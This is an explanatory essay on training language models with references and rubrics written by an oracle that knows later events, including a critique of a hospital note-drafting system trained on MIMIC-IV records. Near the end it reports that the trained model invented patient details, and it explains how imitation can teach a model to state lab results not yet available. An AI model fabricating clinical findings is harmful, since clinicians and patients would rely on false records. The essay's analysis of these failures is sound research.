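# Training AI models on reference answers and rubrics written with knowledge of what happened next

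## What it means to write a reference answer after the outcome is known

To train a language model on open-ended questions, developers need a reference answer for the model to copy or a rubric for scoring the model's own answer. They can create either one from a dated record, such as a hospital admission or a stream of news reports. They cut the record at some moment and show the model only what came before. A writer, often another language model, reads what came after as well, then writes the reference answer or rubric. This ties the training target to real events, but the writer may include things the model could not have worked out from the earlier part of the record.

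An invented hospital case illustrates the danger. A 71-year-old woman comes in with a fever and a urinary infection. By the evening of day two, she has been on ceftriaxone, a common first-choice antibiotic, for thirty hours, and her temperature has not come down. The lab has not yet reported on her blood culture. Her chart mentions that she spent a week in another hospital last month. On day three, the lab reports a bacterium that ceftriaxone does not kill, and the team switches her to meropenem, a stronger drug. She goes home on day nine. Someone who has read the record of all nine days then writes a reference answer to the question of what the team should do about her antibiotics on the evening of day two. The answer reads: "Switch to meropenem. She has not responded, and her recent hospital stay makes resistance more likely. The culture grew a resistant organism."

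Most of that is fair. A careful doctor might have written it on day two, though another might have preferred to wait for the lab result. But no one reading the case on day two could have written the last sentence, because there was no result to cite. The hindsight is easy to miss because the sentence is true.

The *cutoff* is the moment that splits the record, in this case the evening of day two. The *visible past* is everything before the cutoff that the model receives, and the *withheld future* is what happened afterwards. The *oracle* is the person or model that sees the withheld future and writes the question, the *reference answer* or the *rubric* (a list of pass/fail criteria with point weights). The *policy*, or student, is the model in training, which gets only the visible past. *Privileged information* is anything a teacher or grader has in training that the model lacks in use, such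 as the withheld future. *Leakage* is the presence of withheld information where it should not be. *Answerability* is the requirement, which the sentence about the culture fails, that someone reasoning from the visible past alone could answer the question and meet every criterion applied to the answer.

### Two ways of training towards an answer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference answers word by word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, explains that SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining but masks out the prompt, so that the model learns to predict responses and not questions. If $x$ is the visible past together with the question, and $y$ is the reference answer, the loss is

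$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the summed surprise of the model $\pi_\theta$ at each successive token $y_t$ of the reference. Nothing in that sum separates tokens that the chart supports from tokens that it does not. Training makes "she has not responded" likelier after a chart like this one, and it makes "the culture grew a resistant organism" likelier too. In the first case the model can pick up a link between evidence and conclusion. In the second it is closer to picking up a habit of announcing lab results that do not exist yet.

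GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement learning method, and it gives the model no text to copy. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the update makes the better-scoring answers likelier and the others less likely. In its plainest form the signal for answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's average,

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

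So if four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the training reinforces the first, suppresses the last and leaves the middle two alone. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores within the group. Lambert notes that this gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers did equally well or badly. Group sizes vary. Training for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model that relied heavily on GRPO, used sixteen answers per question.

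For mathematics the score can come from checking the final number. For a question about antibiotics it has to come from somewhere else, and this is where rubrics enter. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. In one of their variants a second model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

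$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad c_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

Under GRPO, the withheld future can reach the policy only through a numerical reward. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a hospital system built on this sort of past/future split, calls that reward "past-safe". That seems a little generous, because the reward keeps the text of the future away from the policy but can still reinforce a guess.

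### Where the future gets in

The oracle's knowledge can enter the supervision at four places, and a pipeline that guards one of them may leave the others open.

Knowledge of the outcome can influence the choice of question. Someone who knows that the antibiotics changed on day three may ask about them on day two. A student that meets enough such questions may learn that being asked about a drug change means a change was coming, an inference that is worthless in use. The wording of a question can also reveal the outcome. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), on training models to forecast, includes a prompt that has a model compare each part of a generated question with the true answer and rewrite whatever gives it away. Even an example in the note on answer format counts as a leak if it is close to the true answer. Rewriting can fix the wording, but not the oracle's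 choice of question. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) go further and generate each forecasting question only from news published before the cutoff. Later events still have a small effect on which questions remain, because they discard those whose outcome they cannot later establish with high confidence.

Hindsight enters a reference most plainly through its content, as with the culture result. A harder case is a reference that cites nothing learned later but is worded too confidently. If the last sentence of the invented answer were deleted, "Switch to meropenem" would still lack a "probably", perhaps because its author knew how things went. The same worry arises outside medicine. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) proposes to take problems with known solutions, work backwards to the idea behind each solution, and train a model to come up with such ideas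 in advance. The proposal relies on prompt instructions to limit hindsight bias, and on checking whether a model given the idea can then solve the problem. The paper acknowledges that ideas derived this way may not suit foresight prediction, and the experiments had not yet been run.

The wording of a rubric can also reward knowing the outcome over reasoning well. Suppose the oracle writes three criteria for the invented case: "proposes broader antibiotic cover tonight" (5 points), "asks the lab for an early culture report" (3 points) and "identifies the organism as resistant" (4 points). A careful answer that meets the first two scores 8/12, or 0.67. A reckless answer that proposes broader cover and declares the organism resistant, without asking the lab for a report, scores 9/12, or 0.75, and GRPO then moves the policy towards it. Wording the third criterion as "recognises that resistance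 is a live possibility" would have rewarded the reasoning instead. Rubric writers do put what they know into rubrics, and usually people want them to. When Gunjal and colleagues let the rubric-writing model see reference answers, the trained policy scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded by physicians' rubrics, against 32.0% when the rubric writer worked without them. Those references contained expert knowledge rather than knowledge of the outcome, but a rubric writer that has both has no special reason to use only the first.

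Knowledge of the outcome can also enter at the last step, through the grader's verdict. Even when the rubric contains no later information, the marking can go wrong if the grader can see the reference answer or the later record. Suppose an answer recommends waiting until morning for the lab result and lists warning signs that would require an earlier switch of treatment. That is defensible on day two, but a grader that has just read that the organism was resistant may well fail it on "recommends appropriate treatment". In some systems, later information enters only through the verdict. Turtel and colleagues train a model to give probabilities for future events. A separate model with access to later news decides only whether each event happened, without seeing the forecast. The reward is then the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what occurred, so a forecast of 70% receives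 about −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not.

Two further leaks have nothing to do with how anyone wrote the supervision, and it helps to keep them apart from the four above.

One problem is leakage into the prompt, where the supposedly visible past contains something from after the cutoff. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gives the example of predicting hypertension from records that already list the patient's blood-pressure drugs, which makes the prediction trivial. Summaries are a less visible source of leakage. If the chart given to the policy includes "average temperature during stay", computed over all nine days, the prompt contains information from the future even if every row dated after day two has been removed. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which concerns predicting students' results from the logs of online course software,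 states the rule formally. The inputs at cutoff $t$ must be a function only of the set $\{r : \tau(r) \le t\}$, where $\tau(r)$ is the timestamp of record $r$, and the truncation must come before any aggregating or joining of tables.

The other is leakage into pretrained knowledge, where the prompt is clean but the model's training data covered the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text written after the question date but before the end of the training data carries traces of the outcome. A model asked whether some country will enter a recession by late 2023 may therefore recall the answer from training, even if the benchmark question never appeared there. Telling the model to forget does not reliably help. A model can avoid mentioning later facts while its forecasts still reflect them, so *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measures leakage by the accuracy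 of the forecasts rather than by reading the reasoning. Recognizing a name may be enough to cause leakage. In *From Checker to Forecaster*, Manchuliantsau (2026) had a language model rank start-up companies by their prospects as of a past date. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, it scored 0.678 with the names hidden and 0.761 with them shown. This is only weak evidence, because the test covered 21 companies and the error ranges were wide and overlapping. The most direct remedy, used by Turtel and colleagues, is to train only on events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff.

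### Why use hindsight at all

To avoid these problems, a developer might prefer to have experts write answers using only the information available at the time. One obstacle is cost. Gunjal and colleagues used model-written rubrics because human-written ones in medicine and science were scarce and expensive. An archive of old records, by contrast, already includes the outcomes.

The better argument for using the outcome is that it adds independent evidence. Three doctors asked about the woman on day two may give three different but respectable answers, and Nagar and colleagues write that almost every plausible action in clinical care looks reasonable. A grader confined to the same chart can only add another opinion, and a language model grader may share the student's blind spots. Turtel and colleagues criticize model judges in general for re-evaluating the information the predictor already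 had. The lab report on day three is new information that neither the student nor the author of the reference made up.

Later events are strong evidence about the facts of a case but much weaker evidence about which decision was best, because they show only what followed the decision that was made. The lab report establishes what the organism was. The switch to meropenem shows only what one team did, and the patient's going home on day nine does not show that she would have fared worse on a different treatment.

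### Correct in hindsight, justified at the time

A target is correct in hindsight if it names what turned out to be true or best. It is justified at the time if the visible past supported it. The two usually go together, which is why hindsight is useful, but a target can have either property without the other.

A good decision can end badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a set of psychology experiments, describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Even if the higher life expectancy applies only to patients who survive surgery, he can expect about 13.8 more years with the operation (0.92 × 15) and ten without it. His physician decides to operate. The man recovers in one version of the story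 and dies in the other, but the physician knew the same things in both. If an oracle reads that he died and writes "advise against surgery", its answer fits this man but is misleading about nearly every other patient with the same chart.

A bad decision can also turn out well. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a minor skin complaint and has three drugs. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. Of B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. If B is the cure, a doctor who prescribed it would get the best result, but only by gambling with the patient's life. Jill should prescribe A, but an oracle asked for the best treatment will never write A, because A is never the best drug once the facts are known.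 It will write B for some patients and C for others. A student that imitates those references will prescribe both drugs without knowing which one is the cure, and will kill about half its patients.

Philosophers disagree about what "right" means in such cases. Mason defends the view that the right act is the one a reasonable agent would choose under the uncertainty she faces, and reports that Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, says the right choice is the drug that would actually work. We can train a model without settling this, because the policy has only the visible past to act on either way. But Mason also imagines Jill finding out later that blood type determines which drug cures, and remarking that B would have been the right choice. The next doctor can use that discovery if the blood type was on the chart all along, but otherwise it is only a fact about one patient.

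Baron and Hershey similarly hold that information which arrives only after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was, but they allow outcomes two indirect uses. First, an outcome can hint at what the decision-maker knew. This is a problem with hospital records, because the team at the bedside saw things that nobody wrote down. Their next step may have been justified for them but impossible to infer from the chart alone, which is all the model has. Second, outcomes over a run of similar decisions can correct beliefs about probabilities. One resistant culture on day three tells us very little about what anyone should have written on day two, but a thousand charts like hers, with their lab results, would show how often such a fever means resistance, and a model could properly state that rate on the evening of day two.

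## A hospital system trained on rubrics written from the rest of each patient's stay

CLR-voyance, released in May 2026, trains small language models to answer questions about hospital patients partway through a stay. A larger language model reads the records from the rest of the stay, writes the question, the reference answer and the rubric, and then marks the small model's answers. For more than six months, a public hospital has used a model trained this way to draft notes. Nagar and colleagues print their prompts in full, and these show that most of the system's protections against hindsight are only instructions to a language model, not actual checks.

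### Cutting the record

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. It covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations, according to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes it. For each admission, Nagar and colleagues merge the emergency, ward, intensive care and notes tables into one chronological list of events. The model gets the raw rows, in prompts of up to 65,536 tokens. Using raw rows prevents one kind of leak, in which a summary such as an average over the whole stay reveals later events.

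The cutoff is random. For an admission with $n$ events, the pipeline draws

$$k \sim \mathcal{N}(n/2,\; n/6),$$

forces the draw to lie between 1 and $n-1$, shows the model the first $k$ events and withholds the others. About two thirds of cutoffs therefore land in the middle third of the record. Because the draw counts events rather than hours, a night of dense charting in intensive care can attract more cutoffs than a quiet week on a ward, and a cutoff need not fall at a moment when any doctor had something to decide. Nagar and colleagues call the dataset CLR-POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a formal model of someone who acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of the world. The training is simpler than the name suggests. The policy answers one question, gets one score, and never sees its advice change what happens to a patient.

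The pipeline then removes diagnosis codes from the visible past. Hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge, as *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* explains, and some of them strongly indicate the outcome. For example, a code for brain death makes it easy to predict that the patient died. The filter drops every event whose source name contains "ICD", the name of the coding system. It doesn't remove HCPCS codes, which are used to bill for procedures and services, and one of the published example cases includes them in the patient's context. MIMIC's *hcpcsevents* table gives these codes a date but no time of day, so a pipeline that reads a bare date as midnight would place an evening procedure before a noon cutoff on the same day. Nagar and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

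The paper also lists discharge notes among the model's inputs. A discharge summary describes the whole hospital stay, and the documentation for MIMIC's *discharge* table warns that a note's chart time is not necessarily when someone finished writing it. If the pipeline sorts these notes by chart time, a summary could fall before the cutoff and directly leak later events into the prompt. This may never happen, but the paper includes no test for it.

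### Only patients who did well

Nagar and colleagues exclude every admission followed by death or readmission within two years. They want the withheld part of each stay to show good care rather than harm, which is reasonable if the model will learn from what the team did next. However, MIMIC records deaths outside the hospital only up to one year after discharge, so a patient who died at home after eighteen months would count as a success.

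The larger problem is that the filter selects patients by what happened to them later. Suppose 100 patients have the same borderline chart on day three. The team sends 60 of them home that day, and 15 come back. It keeps the other 40 for two more days, and 4 of those come back. The readmission rate is 25% for early discharge and 10% for staying. After the filter removes the readmitted patients, the data contain 45 who went home early and 36 who stayed, all of whom did well. An oracle that reads how these cases turned out will write "ready for discharge" more often than "keep her in", and it will not see the 15 patients who went home early and came back.

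So the filter removes the cases that would have shown which decisions were dangerous. It probably also removes many patients with heart failure, cancer or other illnesses that bring people back to hospital, and they are a large share of the people any such system would serve. The test admissions were filtered the same way, so the problem cannot show up in the test scores. Nagar and colleagues describe their rubric reward as anchored in "true causal outcomes", but some of these patients will have recovered despite a step that the oracle then records as the reference.

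### Questions, references and rubrics

The oracle, which Nagar and colleagues call the Grounded Judge, is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. For each cutoff, it writes four questions, one each on diagnosis, treatment, procedures, and responding under uncertainty. For each question, it also writes a reference answer, reasoning to support that answer, and a list of source events from the withheld future.

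This step has two constraints, which the paper describes as hard. The question must be answerable from the visible past alone, and at least one future event must support the reference answer. Together they limit the data to things that a good clinician could have anticipated and that then happened. The idea works well in one published case. A patient on a cardiology unit has prescriptions for nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel, and the question is what test or procedure would help to monitor for cardiac complications. The reference answer is an electrocardiogram and a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle. A clinician who saw those three drugs could have suggested the troponin test, and the source for the answer is a troponin result from the next morning.

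However, both constraints exist only as sentences in a prompt. The oracle must write as if it had access to the past alone, must not mention the future, and should use the future only to choose questions and to fill in the source list. The pipeline retries a request when the software fails or the output does not fit the required format. Nagar and colleagues describe no step that tests whether a question is answerable or whether a reference has kept the future out. (Other projects do run such checks, and whether a writer can really set aside an outcome on request is an open matter in its own right.)

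A second call writes the rubric, given the past, the future, the question and the reference answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or distracting behavior. Every rubric must cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and instruction following. The prompt includes the instruction "NEVER mention the future timeline in your rubric". This again applies to the wording, so a criterion can still require something that only the future contained.

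The third call grades the policy's answer. The grader reads the visible past, the question, the answer and the rubric, along with the reference answer, its reasoning and the list of future source events. Nagar and colleagues say that these last three items make the grader aware of the outcome, while the rubric text can still be checked against the past. Knowledge of the outcome can therefore still affect the verdict. Given a criterion such as "correctly identifies the need for diagnostic tests", a grader that sees the next day's events may take "correctly" to mean "as the team did".

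The fallback rubric, which the pipeline uses when it cannot parse the one the oracle wrote, is a worse example. It gives 9 points to an answer that refers to relevant clinical context "such as the identified source from the EHR document", where EHR means electronic health record. In this pipeline, the identified source is the list of future events. Read literally, the criterion rewards the policy for citing events that have not happened yet. The paper does not report the share of training examples that used the fallback.

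### From verdicts to a reward

The reward resembles the one that Gunjal and colleagues use, except that some of the weights $w_j$ are negative. With $c_j$ again equal to 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, it is

$$r = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}\right)\right).$$

The numerator adds up the points for every criterion met, including the negative ones. The denominator counts only the positive points, so avoiding a harmful act earns nothing, while committing one lowers the score. Training also adds two rewards for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, each worth up to 1 point, as much as a perfect rubric score. Once every answer in a GRPO group gets the format right, those rewards cancel out, and only the rubric score affects how the policy changes.

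A published treatment case shows the formula at work, along with a mistake. The patient is on a labor and delivery unit with low hemoglobin, and the question asks which medications to start. The answer recommends oxytocin, iron, intravenous fluids and acetaminophen, much as the reference does, and meets all ten criteria. Nine of them carry positive points that sum to 70. The tenth carries −5, but its text is "mentions appropriate dosing or administration routes for each medication". That is a virtue. The answer had it, so the formula took five points away:

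$$\frac{70-5}{70} = \frac{65}{70} = 0.929.$$

An otherwise identical answer with no doses would have scored 1.0, and GRPO would have moved the policy towards it. The oracle put the wrong sign on a criterion, an error that has nothing to do with hindsight. Such errors may not be rare, because physicians who later reviewed a sample of rubrics kept only 27 of its 71 negative criteria as relevant.

### The 38-hour stay

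Nagar and colleagues present another case as a success for the rubric. A patient is under observation in the emergency department, with a sedative, an antipsychotic and several vitamins on the medication record. About 1.7 hours into the observation, the policy has to name the most appropriate action for reaching a diagnosis. Its answer meets nine of ten criteria and scores 56 out of 62 points, or 0.903. The missed criterion, worth 6 points, was to note "the unusually long ED stay and its diagnostic implications". Nagar and colleagues say that the whole emergency stay lasted about 38 hours and that the rubric "was *designed* to catch" an answer that overlooked this.

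That is fair if the 38 hours were visible at the cutoff, but the paper does not show that they were. It gives neither the time of the cutoff nor the time the patient arrived. It puts the observation admission at 23:39 on February 21 (in a fictitious year, since MIMIC shifts its dates). The future event that the reference cites as its source is the patient's discharge at 07:19 on February 23, less than 32 hours after that admission.

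If the 38 hours ended at discharge, the patient arrived at about 17:20 on February 21, some six hours before the observation admission, which is a believable wait. On this reading, no one at the cutoff could have known how long the stay would be, because the discharge is by construction in the withheld future. On another reading, the patient arrived earlier and left the emergency department shortly before the cutoff, with the discharge following soon after, so the length was already known at the cutoff. But if the 1.7 hours in the question run from the 23:39 admission, the cutoff is at about 01:20 on February 22, and a stay of 38 hours by then would mean that the patient had waited a day and a half before the observation admission.

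The number could also have reached the policy by accident. According to MIMIC's *The edstays table*, a single row holds both a patient's arrival and departure times for the emergency department. The pipeline gives each event one timestamp and shows the row's contents unchanged. If it files that row under the arrival time, the policy can see the departure time from the first minute. Rows in MIMIC's *transfers* table also contain both entry and exit times, and its admissions table includes a discharge time and a flag for death in hospital. A rule that keeps only rows stamped before the cutoff does not remove later times stored inside those rows.

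So the criterion is sound only if the stay was already long by the cutoff. If a row in the prompt revealed the departure time, later information leaked into the prompt. If the prompt showed neither, the rubric relied on later information, and the policy lost nearly a tenth of its score for not mentioning something it could not see. Over many such questions, this rewards guessing.

The reference for the same patient has a related flaw. It recommends documenting the rationale for *not* pursuing inpatient admission. This matches what happened, since the patient went home, but whether to admit the patient should have been an open question while the diagnosis was unknown. The discharge event that supposedly supports the reference shows only that the patient left, so it is not evidence for the targeted lab tests or imaging that the reference also recommends.

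### What the scores measure

Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a smaller model, MedGemma-4B, which Google adapted to medicine. On 7,927 test admissions, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 84.91%, compared with 77.83% for GPT-5 and 75.28% for Qwen3-8B before this training.

Almost three quarters of Qwen3-8B's improvement over the untrained model came after reinforcement learning had finished. GRPO raised its score by less than three points, to 77.95%, about level with GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained model with the original. They took the difference between the two sets of weights, kept the largest 15% of the changes in each row of each weight matrix, and added those to the original model. This raised the score by another 6.96 points. Merging uses no patient data or rubrics, although the changes it keeps came from training on them. Nagar and colleagues think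 it restores a breadth of vocabulary that the training had eroded, such as names of drugs and anatomical sites. Merging did not change MedGemma-4B's overall score.

The model's lead over GPT-5 is widest on completeness, at 21 points, and its answers are also much longer, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000. By category, the lead is 8.0 points on procedures and 7.6 on uncertainty but only 2.7 on diagnosis. (The category scores must be averaged differently, because all four are well below the overall figure for both models.) Nagar and colleagues point out that the right answer depends most directly on what happened to the patient next in the procedures and uncertainty categories, and they take the larger leads there as a sign that outcome-based supervision works. They may be right, but those are also the categories where the oracle has the most opportunity to write its knowledge of events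 into the rubric, and a policy trained on thousands of such rubrics may have learned what this oracle tends to put in them.

The test cannot separate these explanations. It used new admissions, but the same model, with the same prompts and the same access to what happened later, wrote and graded the rubrics for both training and testing. Nagar and colleagues report a p-value below $10^{-300}$ for the difference from GPT-5, which rules out chance but not an effect of that model's grading habits. One of their side experiments suggests how much the rubric matters. They asked Qwen3-32B to pick the better of two answers without a rubric, in spine cases where two surgeons had agreed on a winner. In the comparisons between GPT-5 and CLR-voyance, where the surgeons had always chosen CLR-voyance, Qwen3-32B agreed with them only 9.1% of the time.

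Gains were smaller on tests written by others. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the 8B model rose from 0.364 to 0.415. It gained between 1 and 5 points on four other medical benchmarks, but each had only 200 questions, so any one of these gains could be noise. The merged MedGemma-4B lost 10 points on one of the four, a test of naming diagnoses, although the paper reports that both model families improved on every benchmark. The HealthBench result is decent evidence that the 8B model learned something of general use, but it does not show that the model needed rubrics based on the rest of each patient's stay to learn it.

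### Copying the references

Nagar and colleagues used the same data to compare copying the oracle's answers with learning from its scores. In separate runs from the same starting model, they trained the policy either with SFT to reproduce the oracle's reasoning and reference answer, or with GRPO on the rubric reward. The scores below are percentages and differ by a few hundredths of a point from the headline figures.

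| Starting model | Training | Accuracy | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 66.57 | 58.72 | 75.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on references | 42.10 | 17.83 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO on rubrics | 69.21 | 67.92 | 77.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, then merging | 80.77 | 80.98 | 84.95 |
| MedGemma-4B | None | 20.57 | 8.11 | 27.01 |
| MedGemma-4B | SFT on references | 44.78 | 16.74 | 52.89 |
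| MedGemma-4B | GRPO on rubrics | 56.63 | 43.17 | 63.40 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO, then merging | 64.11 | 54.49 | 63.35 |

SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 23 points. Nagar and colleagues explain the drop without appealing to the oracle's knowledge of the future. They say the reference is a short answer that names one later action, while the rubric rewards a long list of considerations, so a model that copies the reference can earn only a fraction of the points. They add that the oracle's reasoning is a tidy monologue, and that copying it suppresses the exploratory reasoning Qwen3-8B already had. The outputs they read fit this account. Some were a single paragraph of reasoning with a one-line answer, and others contained reasoning but no answer.

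The MedGemma-4B results also fit this explanation. That model did not usually reason before answering, and the same kind of reference nearly doubled its score, mostly through better communication and instruction following. But some references in the published cases list several actions. The one for the woman on the labor unit names four treatments, and another, about pain relief after surgery, gives five pieces of advice. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment tested it, for instance by lengthening the references.

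The comparison does not isolate the effect of leakage, because equally short references written from the visible past alone might have done just as much damage. Nagar and colleagues did not count how often the SFT model stated results that were not in the chart. That is the failure one would expect from copying a hindsight reference, and the rubric score would not necessarily reveal it. The experiment does show that a reference answer can be a poor thing to copy because of its length and style, even when a rubric from the same oracle is usable as a reward.

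On a sample of 200 cases, Nagar and colleagues compared the GRPO model with the SFT model, criterion by criterion. They reported that the GRPO model met 4.7 more completeness criteria per case, which is hard to reconcile with the rubrics the physicians reviewed, where there were only about two per case. The gains in completeness came mainly from mentioning a diagnosis beyond the most likely one and from citing a relevant past lab result or vital sign with its value. A rubric writer who had seen only the chart could have asked for both, since neither depends on knowing what happened next.

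### The physicians' review

Four physicians reviewed the system, two orthopedic surgeons on spine cases and two family doctors on obesity cases. In one part of the study, they completed 230 reviews, each by one physician of one case's rubric, and judged 89.1% of the oracle's criteria relevant. They rejected none of the questions as invalid.

The review was not designed to detect hindsight, so those numbers don't show that the rubrics are free of it. The physicians' screen showed the oracle's reference answer and the patient's later outcomes, which were in a panel labeled as invisible to the models. (Elsewhere the paper states that reviewers in the comparison of models saw only the past, which contradicts its description of the screen.) The physicians were instructed to assess whether each criterion was suitable for judging an answer, not whether someone at the cutoff could have met it. A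 physician who can see that the stay lasted 38 hours could easily overlook that the policy didn't have this information.

Even so, the review found some leakage. Nagar and colleagues acknowledge that "a small number" of criteria quoted a future event verbatim and could penalize a reasonable answer, but they do not say how many. To fix this, they put the physicians' corrections into the rubric-writing prompt as examples, but they do not report measuring whether it worked. It might help with verbatim quotation, which is easy to recognize, but perhaps not with a criterion like the one about the long stay, which quotes nothing.

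The physicians also graded the policy's answers, which allows a check on the automatic grader. The grader and the physicians agreed on 76.7% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nagar and colleagues call this substantial, though 0.42 is usually called "moderate" on the scale they cite. Kappa between the physicians in each pair was 0.70. The grader's score for a whole answer differed from the physicians' by 0.16 on average, more than twice the gap between CLR-voyance and GPT-5. Averaging over thousands of cases will cancel random errors of that size but not a consistent bias.

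In blind comparisons, the surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 85.6% of the time, while the family doctors preferred it 48.0% of the time, which is a tie. Length makes the surgeons' verdict hard to interpret. Across all comparisons where both surgeons agreed on the winner, they picked the longer answer 98.7% of the time, and against GPT-5 the longer answer was CLR-voyance's in every case. The surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds, hardly enough time to read two answers totaling well over a thousand words. One surgeon liked longer answers because missing something counts as negligence. A family doctor wanted the answer first and fewer tests. Nagar and colleagues mention win rates corrected for length, but the appendix they point to has only the share of verdicts that went to the longer answer.

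The most worrying finding is that the model sometimes invented patient details. Of the 387 written comments, 37 describe content with no support in the chart. In fourteen cases the model wrote about a 45-year-old man having a heart attack when the patient was a woman of 70 or 74. Elsewhere it made up blood-gas values that reversed the diagnosis. Nagar and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-8B had memorized the 45-year-old before they trained it. This is different from leakage, since nothing in these patients' futures resembled him. But the grader checks only the criteria on its list, so the model loses no reward for inventing a patient unless a criterion happens to forbid it. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding a reward for staying faithful to the record, which might also discourage the model from reporting culture results that have not come back.

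### In the hospital

At the partner hospital, clinicians assign parts of a note to the model, then edit or accept the draft before saving it. The team had trained an earlier model on the hospital's own notes. It learned the hospital's style but did badly on sections that call for judgment, such as the assessment and the plan. CLR-voyance now drafts those sections, and the system produces thousands of notes a day. Nagar and colleagues report that it has processed 1.03 trillion tokens, but they give no figures for how often clinicians accept or correct the drafts, or for patient outcomes. The deployment shows that a hospital finds the drafts worth having, but it cannot show whether their advice improved because the rubric writer knew what happened during the rest of each patient's stay.

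### The missing comparison

To test whether the rubric writer's access to the future helped, Nagar and colleagues would have needed a second policy, trained in the same way on rubrics that the same oracle wrote from the visible past alone. They did not train one. They compare their model with GPT-5, other medical models and its own starting point, all of which differ from it in other ways too. Rubrics written from the past alone might have included most of the same criteria, since much of what GRPO taught the model was to list alternatives and cite the chart. Or they might have missed the one consideration that mattered for a particular patient, which the outcome is supposed to supply.

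The experiment should not take long. Nagar and colleagues report that an outside researcher, using coding agents and only the paper, rebuilt the whole pipeline, including training, in under a day. For the second version, researchers would delete the rest of the stay from the oracle's prompts and withhold the source events from the grader. Judging the two policies fairly would be harder, because each set of rubrics would favor the policy trained on it. Physicians who had seen only the chart up to the cutoff could judge them instead.

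## What a model learns from targets that depend on facts it cannot see

Even without that comparison, the loss functions partly determine what a model can learn from an oracle that knows the future. Suppose that a hundred charts look like that of the woman with the urinary infection on the evening of day two. In thirty of those cases the culture will be positive, meaning here that it grows one particular drug-resistant organism, and in the other seventy it will not. No two real charts are identical, so "look like" means that nothing in the visible past helps distinguish the thirty from the seventy.

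### The average over possible futures

Write $x$ for the visible past, $f$ for the withheld future and $y$ for the reference answer. The oracle's references come from a distribution $p(y \mid x, f)$, while the model $\pi(y \mid x)$ has only $x$. Over many records with the same past, the average SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{f \mid x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, f)}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

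$$\text{where}\quad \bar p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \mid x}\big[p(y \mid x, f)\big].$$

The two sides are equal because $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ does not depend on $f$, so we can average over futures first. The right-hand side equals the entropy of $\bar p$ plus the KL divergence from $\bar p$ to $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best the model can do is therefore to match $\bar p$, the mixture of references the oracle would write after this past, with each future weighted by how often it occurs.

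Some loss remains even then, and it has two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(Y \mid x, F) + I(Y; F \mid x).$$

The first part of the remaining loss arises because the oracle could phrase the same answer in many ways. The second is the conditional mutual information between reference and future, which measures how much easier the reference is to predict from the past and future together than from the past alone. Neither more training nor a larger model can remove this second part, because the model doesn't have the future as an input. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of this result for a student that matches a teacher's whole distribution over the next token. In that case the wording term drops out, and the remaining loss is exactly the mutual information. The paper also shows that the best student is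 at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average.

If the hundred references differ only in reporting a positive or a negative culture, the gap is $-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx 0.61$ nats, or 0.88 bits. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first word that reveals the result, because in training the model predicts each later token with the earlier reference tokens in view. When the model writes its own answer, it samples a result at that word and then continues in a way that fits, so an invented lab result can appear in a coherent paragraph.

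The formula also gives a partial test of answerability. If the oracle would have written the same sentence whatever happened next, the mutual information is zero and the model can learn the sentence in full. "Resistance is a live possibility" passes this test, but "the culture grew a resistant organism" fails because it depends on the result. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which describes a way to build training data for tool-using agents, applies the same bound to hints and identifiers that only the data collector can see, and uses it to justify excluding actions that the visible context does not support. A reference can pass the test and still be wrong. If it declared resistance in all hundred cases, it would have zero mutual information with the future but be wrong in seventy of them.

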